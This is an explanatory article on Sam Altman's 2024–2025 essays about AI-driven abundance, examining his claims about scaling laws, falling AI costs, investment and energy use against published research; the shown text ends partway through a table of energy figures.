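# Sam Altman's essays on a gentle, abundant singularity (2024–2025)

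## What are the three essays, and what do they predict?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. *The Intelligence Age*, *Three Observations* and *The Gentle Singularity* are three short essays on artificial intelligence that he published between September 2024 and June 2025. In them he predicts that machine intelligence will become very cheap and make the world far richer. He also expects people to adapt as it comes, so that a change that sounds violent in advance will feel fairly ordinary to live through.

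OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because, as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) recounted, they feared that AI of broad human or superhuman ability could slip out of control, and they trusted a nonprofit to build it more than they trusted Google. Altman and his colleagues later settled on another approach to safety, called iterative deployment: putting the technology into many people's hands early, so that the public could get used to it and expose its flaws. Much of Altman's confidence about adaptation in the essays comes from this practice. The main example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022 and which had more than 300 million weekly users by January 2025, by Altman's count. The business is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a declared public purpose. Altman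 was still running it in August 2026, when SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) covered his worry that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI.

### The vocabulary

Altman's central term is artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Three Observations*, Altman admits that the term is weakly defined and takes it to mean "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". OpenAI's formal definition, reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), is stricter and requires AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. A system could meet the essay's definition while people still outperform it at most paid jobs, so any claim that AGI is near depends on which definition the speaker is using.

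Superintelligence is a further stage, in which AI is far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI had earlier described it as "vastly smarter than humans", a phrase VentureBeat repeated when the first essay appeared.

The singularity is a period in which AI-driven change becomes so fast that people cannot predict or follow it. It has no agreed threshold or set date (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole that nothing can cross back over. Yet in a December 2026 podcast, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). The two statements are consistent if we take the metaphor literally, since a traveller falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon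 before reaching the singularity inside it.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people in the field call it fast or slow according to how long it takes. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better, could make it fast. Fortune (2026) reported that some people hope this process would yield a breakthrough in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people want. Many safety experts fear instead that capabilities would advance faster than alignment in an "intelligence explosion". Altman's target for alignment is what we "collectively really want over the long-term".

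Developers first train a model on data, then run it to answer questions or do tasks. Running the model is called inference. Both training and inference use computing power, which the industry calls "compute". A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the data and compute used to train it. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In the essays, abundance means that intelligence and energy, and therefore most goods, are plentiful and cheap.

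### *The Intelligence Age* (23 September 2024)

Altman posted the first essay to his personal website on a Monday, and Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) called it a manifesto two days later. The essay begins by arguing that people today can do more than their ancestors could because each generation inherits better tools and institutions, not because of genes. Altman writes that "society itself is a form of advanced intelligence", in the text that Losey (2024), a lawyer, reproduced with his own commentary. He expects AI to add to this inheritance. Over the next couple of decades, he predicts, each person will get a team of virtual experts, and each child will get a tutor for any subject, in any language, at the child's own pace. He expects similar improvements in healthcare and software. He predicts a shared prosperity in which "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now",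 though he adds that prosperity doesn't necessarily make people happy.

Altman believes this because "deep learning worked". Deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT, trains large, many-layered networks on data. He adds that it "got predictably better with scale" and that people kept giving it more resources. He describes the discovery as an algorithm that can learn the underlying rules behind any body of data, and says that however long he thinks about it, he can't fully take in how consequential it is. He infers from past improvement that the method will keep improving. He acknowledges that details remain to be worked out, but thinks it is a mistake to get distracted by any one of them, because "we will solve the remaining problems".

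Altman predicts that AI models will soon serve as personal assistants that act for their users, for instance by coordinating a patient's medical care. Later, they will become good enough to help build the next generation of AI and speed up science in all fields. Readers seized on his next prediction: "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". Altman allowed that it might take longer. Two thousand days from publication is March 2030 and three thousand is December 2032, so the phrase suggests the early 2030s without committing him to a year.

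The obstacle in this essay is the cost of compute. Lowering it enough to put AI into as many hands as possible takes enormous quantities of chips and energy, and supplying them is the essay's most specific demand. If the world builds too little, Altman warns (text in Losey), AI will be a scarce resource that people fight wars over and that serves mostly the rich. He grants that the story will not be entirely positive but gives only one example, the labour market. He expects significant change there in the coming years, both good and bad, but thinks most jobs will change more slowly than most people suppose. The rewards he lists for the longer run are much larger: a repaired climate, a space colony and "the discovery of all of physics".

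### *Reflections* and *Three Observations* (January and February 2025)

*Reflections*, posted on 5 January 2025 between the first and second essays, is mostly memoir. Altman looks back on two years of ChatGPT and on the Friday in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired him over a video call, though he was back within days. He calls the episode a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, himself included. Near the end, he goes further than his September forecast. He writes that OpenAI is now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", and that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" during 2025 and materially change what companies produce. He also says the company is beginning to aim past AGI at superintelligence, with which "we can do anything else".

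The first essay placed superintelligence at the end of a long build-out. In *Reflections*, Altman treats the route to AGI as known and turns to planning for what comes after it. The essay also contains the plainest statement of iterative deployment in these texts. Altman writes that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually, so that society has time to adapt and the company can learn from experience.

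*Three Observations* followed on 9 February. It opens with OpenAI's mission, "to ensure that AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) benefits all of humanity". Altman sees AGI in one sense as another tool in a line that includes electricity, the transistor and the internet, though he is also tempted to say that this time is different. His three observations are about the economics of AI: a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources behind it, the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and the value of further intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If these hold, he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

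Altman then asks the reader to imagine a software engineering agent that can eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company could do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It won't have the biggest new ideas, it will need a lot of supervision, and it will be "surprisingly bad" at some things, so it is comparable to a junior colleague. Since no single agent is brilliant, the example depends on having many of them. He asks the reader to imagine a thousand, or a million, and then the same in every field of knowledge work.

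Altman expects AI's effects to be uneven. Some industries will hardly change, while scientific progress may become much faster, and he thinks this may matter more than any other effect. Many goods should become dramatically cheaper, because the costs of intelligence and energy currently limit so much, but luxuries and things in fixed supply, such as land, may become even more expensive. He compares AI to the transistor, which spread through almost all of the economy until people stopped thinking about it. He expects AI's gains to spread just as widely, but adds a reservation that the first essay lacks. Technology has tended to improve health and wealth on average, he writes, but it doesn't guarantee more equality, and the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". Early intervention may be necessary. He suggests a "compute budget" that would let everyone on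 Earth use a lot of AI, although he also thinks that driving down the cost of intelligence might achieve much of the same result.

In the political part of the essay, Altman argues for empowering individuals. He writes that there will probably be some unpopular decisions and limitations for safety, but as AGI gets closer, he wants the general direction to be towards more individual control, including more open-sourcing (publishing models for others to run and modify). He sees the likely alternative as authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance and taking away their people's autonomy. By 2035, he writes, anyone should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as all of humanity had in 2025.

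### *The Gentle Singularity* (10 June 2025)

Four months later, Altman now writes that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" and that humanity is close to building superintelligence. He is surprised by how normal this feels, with no robots walking the streets and people still dying of disease. But he thinks the least likely part of the work, the scientific insights that led to OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models, is already done.

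Altman then makes a series of dated predictions. He says that agents capable of real cognitive work have arrived in 2025, that systems that can work out novel insights will likely arrive in 2026, and that robots that can do tasks in the real world may arrive in 2027. By 2030, he expects a single person to be able to get far more done than in 2020. In the 2030s, he expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant". He regards these as the long-standing limits on human progress, so with good governance, their abundance could "theoretically" bring anything else. He finds it hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, but suggests they might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonizing space the next.

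Altman expects several self-reinforcing loops to drive this progress. AI already helps scientists, including some who work on AI. If the tools let them do a decade's research in a year, or in a month, he says, the rate of progress will obviously be different. He says this isn't yet an AI rewriting its own code without human help, but he calls it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". In a second loop, the value that AI creates pays for more data centres, which run more AI. A third would begin if people built the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots then mined the minerals, drove the trucks and ran the factories that produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. As the production of data centres becomes automatic, Altman reasons, the cost of intelligence should fall towards the cost of the electricity it uses. He puts an average ChatGPT query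 at about 0.34 watt-hours, or what an oven uses in a little over a second.

Altman thinks the change will feel gentle because people's expectations rise as AI improves. Someone amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon asks when it will write a beautiful novel. He writes that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the least that anybody will accept. An exponential curve looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back, but it is one smooth curve, and he expects that living through it will feel "impressive but manageable". He also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear. But he thinks the world will get richer so quickly that it can seriously consider policies it could never have afforded before, and that a new social contract will emerge gradually.

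The essay closes with a two-step plan to solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Altman thinks users should have a lot of freedom within broad bounds that society decides on, and that the sooner the world starts discussing those bounds, the better. The last line is a wish: "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence."

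### What stays constant and what shifts

Altman holds three views throughout the essays, which span nine months. The first is that intelligence will be cheap. He wants to drive down the cost of compute in the first essay and to push the cost of intelligence as low as possible in the second, and in the third he writes that "intelligence too cheap to meter" is well within grasp. The second is that everyone should have access to it, whether as a personal team of experts, a compute budget or a widely available superintelligence. The third is that people will adapt, which he illustrates with figures from the past. In 2024 he chooses a lamplighter, whose job nobody wants today and who would find today's prosperity unimaginable. In June 2025 he chooses a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago, who would think modern office workers had "fake jobs". He uses both to argue that future work may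 look trivial to us and still satisfy the people who do it. He also expects familiar parts of private life to continue. In the February essay people still fall in love, hike and get into fights online, and in June they still love their families and swim in lakes.

The essays differ, however, on the main obstacle. In September 2024 it is building enough chips and power stations, and having the will to do so. In February 2025 Altman writes that the technical road looks fairly clear, and he turns to public policy and to how power is distributed between states and citizens, and between owners and workers. In June 2025 he puts alignment first in *The Gentle Singularity*, the only one of the three essays to mention it by name. He was still writing about infrastructure in September 2025, when a further post, *Abundant Intelligence*, set out the aim of a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new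 AI infrastructure every week, both for training models and for running them.

Altman's account of the timing also changes. In the first essay, AI that helps to build better AI was "further down the road", but nine months later he saw a larval form of it at work. Superintelligence went from being possible in a few thousand days to being something humanity was close to building. These claims don't contradict each other, since only about 260 of those days had passed, but the tone shifts from predicting progress to reporting it.

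### Whose view is it?

All three essays are short personal posts. The longest has nearly 2,000 words, according to *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a newsletter article that interprets the post as a strategically timed counternarrative. The essays cite very little and give no references for their figures, such as the energy a query uses. At the end of *Three Observations*, Altman thanks the OpenAI researchers Josh Achiam, Boaz Barak and Aleksander Madry for reviewing drafts.

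The pronouns don't make clear whom Altman is speaking for. In *The Intelligence Age* he expresses confidence as "I" ("I'm confident we'll get there"), while *Three Observations* uses "we" almost throughout, starting with "our mission". In *The Gentle Singularity*, "we" can mean OpenAI ("a superintelligence research company"), the AI industry or the human race, and the meaning sometimes changes within a few lines. At one point Altman specifies which he means: "We (the whole industry, not just OpenAI) are building a brain for the world."

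OpenAI's use of the essays is better evidence. It took up the first one almost at once. OpenAI's *Economic Blueprint* (2025), a set of U.S. policy proposals published that January, cites "our CEO Sam Altman" and repeats his line about everyone's lives becoming better than anyone's life is now. OpenAI's proposals for the U.S. AI Action Plan (2025), which the company sent to the White House in March, opened with Altman's image of standing at the doorstep of the next leap in prosperity. OpenAI also used the essay's title as a slogan. Its forum lists a Super Bowl advertisement called "Introducing the Intelligence Age", and it named a 2026 policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. According to Fortune (2026), that paper came from OpenAI's global affairs team, which deals with governments. The first essay can therefore fairly count as company policy on prosperity and infrastructure.

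OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, published under the company's name in November 2025, is the nearest equivalent to the later essays. Much of it resembles Altman's blog posts. It says that daily life will feel "surprisingly constant", that society will co-evolve with the technology, and that adults should be free to use AI "within broad bounds defined by society". But it estimates that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls fortyfold each year, where Altman had written tenfold. It also calls the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and, unlike the June essay, raises the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it nears recursive self-improvement.

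The essays also don't bind OpenAI to anything. In a footnote to *Three Observations*, Altman says that his use of "AGI" there is not meant to alter the definitions that govern the company's partnership with Microsoft. He calls the footnote silly, but it clearly suggests that he meant the essay to explain his thinking and that OpenAI's obligations were set out elsewhere.

Altman also signed several statements of this kind on OpenAI's own site in 2026. In April, Altman (2026) warned in *Our principles* that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the company's plan in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) and wrote that an international organization should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*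 that on 30 November Altman argued in a company blog post for deliberate choices on the way to superintelligence, and called in an accompanying statement for limits on how smart it can get relative to people.

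## Do Altman's three observations about AI economics hold?

Altman repeatedly predicts cheap and plentiful intelligence in these essays, but he gives an economic argument for it only in *Three Observations*. Researchers have good data on his first two claims, about what improves AI and what it costs. They have very little on the third, about what it is worth, though his conclusion about investment depends most on that claim.

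### Is intelligence the log of resources?

Altman writes that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He says these resources are chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. A base-10 log goes up by one whenever the amount goes up tenfold, so if a billion dollars buys a model at level 9, level 10 costs ten billion and level 11 costs a hundred billion.

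Altman's evidence is the scaling laws, which he describes as accurate over many orders of magnitude. OpenAI researchers published the best-known ones in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For training compute, the law has this form:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the compute, C₀ is a constant the researchers fitted to their data, and L is the test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text in passages it hasn't seen. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln L = 0.05 × (ln C₀ − ln C), so the log of the error falls in a straight line as the log of the compute rises. Altman's claim follows if we define intelligence as minus the log of the error, but that definition is a choice, because the formula contains only compute and prediction error.

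The philosopher Toby Ord shows how weak these returns are in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). With an exponent of 0.05, halving the error takes twenty doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. The exponents for the other two inputs imply about 2,000 times as much data or a model 8,000 times as large. A later study, known as the Chinchilla paper, found that resources have to grow even faster than this. Ord also points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly 70 times as much compute as the model before. He argues that people in most fields would see the need for such a large increase in resources for one visible improvement as a sign that the approach was failing. Computer scientists usually call a problem intractable when steady gains need exponentially growing resources.

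Ord finds AI progress impressive over time but not per dollar. Developers had a lot of room to increase their spending, and they did. By the estimates he cites, training compute grew fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three, which together increased effective compute twelvefold a year. But better algorithms lower the cost of every step by the same factor, so each step still costs the same multiple of the one before. Ord concludes that the scaling laws are proof of "poor but predictable scaling".

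Altman and Ord therefore agree about the mathematics. Altman stresses the predictability, writing that it appears one can spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and keep getting gains. The fitted curves support continued gains over the range researchers have tested, but they don't justify the word "arbitrary", because power, chip production or training data could run short before money does.

Test scores are closer than prediction error to what most people mean by intelligence, and the log law holds fairly well for them too. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, draw on earlier findings that scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) rise with the log of the compute spent on running a model, until they approach the maximum. In their own data, much of the recent improvement on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, came from spending more.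 Scores improved only about half as fast once they held the cost of running the test constant. Spending mattered much less on a competition mathematics exam and a software engineering test, perhaps because new training methods had improved those skills without making the models more expensive to run. So a model's ability doesn't depend on resources alone, even roughly.

Mike Brock, who writes the newsletter *Notes from the Circus*, makes a more basic objection in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026). He argues that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. He borrows a test from the psychologist Joel Michell: an attribute is a quantity only if we can both rank its instances and add them, so that a larger amount consists of smaller ones. Length meets this test, but IQ scores don't, because they give a person's place relative to a reference group. Someone who scores 140 doesn't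 have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70. Brock compares this to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. Altman's third claim depends on the phrase "linearly increasing intelligence", which has no definite meaning if intelligence can only be ranked.

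Brock regards the psychologist Charles Spearman's work as the serious reply. In 1904 Spearman found that children who scored high on one mental test usually scored high on others, and inferred that all intellectual activity shares a common function. AI models show a similar pattern. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 4,605 benchmark scores to fit a single capability number to each of 782 models, and the resulting ranking agreed closely with a separate index.

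But Zhu's checks also give Brock some support. Six of the benchmarks behaved as if some models had seen the questions in training. Removing those benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but it greatly changed the distances between them. Under two of Zhu's three methods, the extra price associated with one more step of capability fell by about half. We can therefore say with some confidence which of two models is more capable, but not how large the difference is.

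A second reply is to drop the word "intelligence" and ask how the value of AI responds to spending on it, since both are in dollars. Brock objects to one version of this. He cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 to count AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, and he argues that earnings depend on buyers as well as on the thing sold. A translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation pushes down her rates. This is a good argument against defining intelligence by profit, but it matters less to an investor, who wants to know what a larger model will be worth and doesn't need to settle whether it is more intelligent. Brock's objection therefore weakens Altman's wording more than it weakens the case for investment.

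### Does the cost fall tenfold a year?

Altman illustrates his second claim, the tenfold yearly fall in cost, with two OpenAI models. He writes that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Tokens are the short chunks of text that models read and write, and developers charge for them by the million.

List prices don't support Altman's example of a 150-fold fall from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $5 for GPT-4o in May 2024, a sixfold fall. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model released that July at 15 cents, was 200 times cheaper than GPT-4. Altman may have been thinking of GPT-4o mini, perhaps with some average of input and output prices, but he named GPT-4o. The example also fits badly with his own rule, because a 150-fold fall in about sixteen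 months is more than fortyfold a year.

The rule itself has better support. The research group Epoch AI published the most direct test in September 2026, summarized in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The test used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score over three years. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or about thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond with one of OpenAI's reasoning models cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

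The rate varied by subject, from 7 to 10 times a year on the game-based puzzles to 16 to 19 times a year on mathematics. The cost of matching a given score falls about 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. They warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market, and that readers shouldn't take their numbers as exact.

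Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found that costs fell somewhat more slowly, by five to ten times a year, from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price on offer, then estimated how that cost changed over time for models with the same score. This method accounts for the many extra tokens that newer models often use to "think" at length, which price lists don't show. They estimated that better algorithms accounted for about a threefold improvement a year, and better hardware and stronger competition for the rest. Their estimate of the overall fall covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When they included every model, the fall was slower by almost half.

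Zhu, by contrast, matched 21,024 list prices to his capability scale and found that the price per token for a given capability fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, which is less than a twofold fall. His other methods of handling error gave figures from about 30% to 60%. The decline came in steps, when new and more capable models went on sale at similar prices, and almost none of it came from sellers cutting the price of existing models. From January to July 2026, the price for a given capability didn't fall at all.

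These figures conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye followed a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model and setting that will reach a particular score. Zhu measured list prices across the whole market, including many models that such a buyer would never choose. He also tried to measure the price of a completed task but couldn't establish whether it was falling. His task data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so he says they can't test the thirteenfold figure. Altman referred to "the cost to use a given level of AI", which is closer to what Roodman and Bye measured. By that standard, his tenfold figure was about right and perhaps a little low. A company that picks a model and stays with it would save much less.

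List prices can also be a poor guide to which model costs less to run. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on twelve kinds of task and found that in 32% of the pairs, the model with the lower list price cost more in total. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more to run across all the tasks, because models vary widely in how many tokens and steps they need.

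Altman leaves out that the best AI has been getting more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost rises between three and eighteen times a year for frontier models, which are larger and reason for longer. They mention that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on one set of puzzles. This is roughly what Altman's first two claims together imply. A fixed level of ability becomes cheap, so the phrase he used that June, "intelligence too cheap to meter", describes the cost of last year's intelligence. Anyone who wants the next level has to pay to multiply the resources again.

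Altman adds that lower prices lead to much more use. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. This fits Altman's claim, but the models were improving at the same time, so lower prices can't explain all of the increase.

### The sum behind the 2035 prediction

Altman's prediction that anyone in 2035 could command the intellect of everyone in 2025 follows arithmetically from the second claim. If the price of AI falls tenfold each year, it falls ten-billion-fold in ten years, and about 8.2 billion people were alive in 2025. If a person could afford AI equal to one human mind in 2025, the same money would buy the equivalent of ten billion minds in 2035.

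Because the rate compounds, small differences in it have enormous effects on the result.

| Fall in cost per year | Where the rate comes from | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Zhu, list prices across the market | about 160-fold |
| 4.7-fold | Roodman and Bye, a score first reached two years ago | about 5 million-fold |
| 10-fold | Altman | 10 billion-fold |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average for all scores | about 138 billion-fold |

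Altman's calculation depends on the price of one fixed level of ability, that of a human mind, continuing to fall for a decade. The average fall of thirteenfold a year would be more than enough if it lasted that long, but Roodman and Bye found that the fall slows as a level gets older. If the annual rate declines steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over the first two years and then stays there, the price falls about 80 million-fold in ten years, roughly a hundredth of the fall Altman's calculation requires.

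The starting point is doubtful as well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the group tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own daily work, and none met its standard for an employee. These models are better than nearly everyone at some things, including mathematics, but in 2025 no one could buy a full substitute for one capable person at any price. It also isn't obvious that eight billion copies of one model would equal eight billion people, who know different things and make different mistakes.

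The prediction also depends on the supply of AI agents. Stewart gives an upper bound of nearly two billion for the number that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. Giving one person the equivalent of humanity would take four times that many. Giving it to everyone, as Altman seems to intend, would take about 67 billion billion agents, and the number would have to grow about fifteenfold a year for nine years. Current trends come close. Epoch AI found that hardware capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and a threefold yearly gain from algorithms would raise total growth to nearly fourteenfold. But nine years at that pace means expanding hardware capacity about 900,000-fold, and the calculation leaves out electricity, which limits how far the cost can fall. The prediction could come true only if several of the industry's steepest trends continue until 2035 without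 slowing.

### Does value grow faster than spending?

If only Altman's first claim held, the case for investing would weaken with every step, because each equal gain in intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before. His third claim is that the socioeconomic value of those equal gains is "super-exponential", which could justify the rising cost.

A little algebra shows why he needs something so strong. Let R be the resources spent, I the intelligence they buy and V the value of that intelligence. The first claim gives

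I = ln R

Now suppose that value grows exponentially with intelligence, at a rate c:

V = e^(cI) = e^(c ln R) = R^c

The exponential and the logarithm cancel, so value is an ordinary power of spending. Ten times the spending brings ten times the value if c is 1, about three times if c is one half, and about thirty-two times if c is one and a half. So even exponential growth in value gives increasing returns only if c is above 1. Super-exponential growth would eventually give increasing returns. If V is e^(I²), for instance, then V = R^(ln R), and the exponent rises with spending. Once it passes 1, each dollar brings in more than the one before.

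If Altman is wrong and c is below 1, investment can still be profitable for a long time, since even a shrinking return may exceed the cost. But beyond some level of spending, another dollar brings back less than a dollar, and exponentially growing investment will reach that level.

Altman offers no evidence for the third claim. The best argument for it is probably that the value of AI depends on thresholds. A system that can almost design a working drug may be worth little, while one that can do it reliably may be worth a great deal. Ord argues similarly in his essay for Forethought that AI that could replace more than half of all human labour, or bring forward centuries of scientific advances, might justify almost any cost of getting there. He also thinks it entirely possible that financial returns grow faster than spending, which would explain why a few companies each invest as much as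 they can. But companies would also invest this way if they merely believed returns grew that fast, or feared being left behind. Thresholds also produce jumps in value at particular points, and the next tenfold increase in spending may not reach one.

Market prices give some idea of what buyers will pay for more capable models. In Zhu's data, a model one standard deviation more capable than another costs about 1.5 to 2.7 times as much per token, depending on the method. Zhu's regression assumes that price rises exponentially with capability, so it can't show whether the true curve is steeper. Prices also depend on competition. Du found that reasoning models cost 83 times as much as other models in the third quarter of 2024. Buyers paid this premium partly because they had no alternative. It vanished for a time early in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 at 55 cents per million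 input tokens, against $15 for OpenAI's o1.

OpenAI's finances allow a rough estimate of c. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute triples each year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). If revenue and spending both triple, c is about 1, and returns are roughly proportional to spending. The true figure could be lower, because better algorithms would have brought in some of the new revenue without extra spending. It could also be higher, because much of the spending goes on research for future models, and because revenue leaves out whatever people gain from ChatGPT beyond what they pay. One year of data from one company can't settle the question, but it shows no sign of super-exponential value.

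### Is there "no reason" for investment to stop?

Even if the third claim is true, Altman's conclusion follows from it less directly than he suggests. The claim is about *socioeconomic* value, which goes to everyone, while investors get only what AI companies can charge for. The second claim implies that they can't charge much for long. If the cost of matching a new ability initially falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, the company that paid to develop it has months to earn its money back before rivals sell the same thing for very little. Those falling prices benefit users but could ruin the companies that cause them. Altman never discusses this tension between his second claim and his conclusion.

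This matters because OpenAI is losing money. The Next Web reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter, so the company was spending about two dollars for every dollar it took in. If c is about 1 and the rest of the business doesn't change, tripling spending would triple both revenue and the loss. To break even, OpenAI needs returns that increase with scale, costs that fall faster than its prices, or customers who keep paying for the newest model. Its growth may also have slowed. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December 2026 that annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

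Critics have long suspected that the essays are really for investors. SiliconANGLE's article *Sam Altman says superintelligence is on the way* (2024) described the first essay, *The Intelligence Age*, as essentially a plea for more AI infrastructure. It quoted Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, who had marked up the essay with corrections and called it "a sales piece, not a work of science". That essay appeared five months before the three observations, but the charge fits them at least as well, because they end with a statement about investment. Altman is open about the financial connection. In *Abundant Intelligence* (September 2025), he wrote that "increasing compute is the literal key to increasing revenue" and promised to explain later that year how OpenAI would pay for it.

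Altman's interest in these claims doesn't make them false. He needed investors to believe that AI was getting about ten times cheaper each year, and by Epoch's measure it got cheaper even faster. He can also see OpenAI's internal costs and research results, which most of his critics can't. His interest is a reason to check his claims, and to scrutinize most closely the ones nobody can check yet. It may also explain some of his choices, such as using the 150-fold example and omitting the rising cost of the best models.

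As a forecast, "no reason to stop in the near future" has done well so far. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Investors became more doubtful that autumn. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) reported that an index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. After one especially bad day in November, Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) listed investors' worries, including how companies would finance the spending and what it would return. Share prices can fall for bad reasons and recover, so this doesn't refute Altman. But OpenAI loses money and depends on outside capital, and its investors could stop paying for larger models even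 if the scaling laws still hold.

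## Would cheap intelligence and energy make everything else abundant?

Altman argues that making intelligence and energy plentiful should make most other things plentiful too, because they are "the fundamental limiters on human progress". His forecast relies on automation lowering the cost of AI to that of the electricity it uses, and on robots building more robots until physical work is as cheap as mental work.

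Much of this argument appeared earlier in Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Moore's law is the observation that computer chips get about twice as good for the same price every two years, and Altman imagined housing, education, food and clothing doing the same. According to a reader's summary, Scrapbox's *Moore's Law for Everything*, people can become better off by earning more or by paying less, and lower prices are the best way to make a whole society richer. Labour adds to prices, so construction robots, AI doctors and AI teachers would bring them down. Altman's example was a house that robots build with solar power, on land the buyer already owns, from materials they mine on site. Apart from the land, the house would cost little more than the rent of the robots, and robots made by other robots would rent for less.

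### How much electricity does AI use?

Altman estimates that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, which makes the electricity look almost free. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, each query costs about 0.0034 cents in electricity, so a dollar would pay for ten queries a day for about eight years.

Altman gave no method for the figure, as Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) noted in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They metered Google's machines, including idle ones and the cooling, and found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) reports a median of 0.31 watt-hours from simulations of large models running on busy servers. Both companies sell AI and have an interest in a low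 number. But in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, written for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) estimated only 0.6 watt-hours for a short prompt to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Altman's figure is therefore credible for short chats in 2025. It isn't strictly comparable with Google's or Microsoft's, because he gave an average and they gave medians, and a few very long queries can raise an average a lot.

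But the essays are mostly about agents, which use far more energy. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compiles 134 published estimates of energy use and derives a typical value for each kind of task. The costs below assume 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

| Task | Energy (watt-hours) | Cost of the electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.0034 cents |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 0.047 cents |
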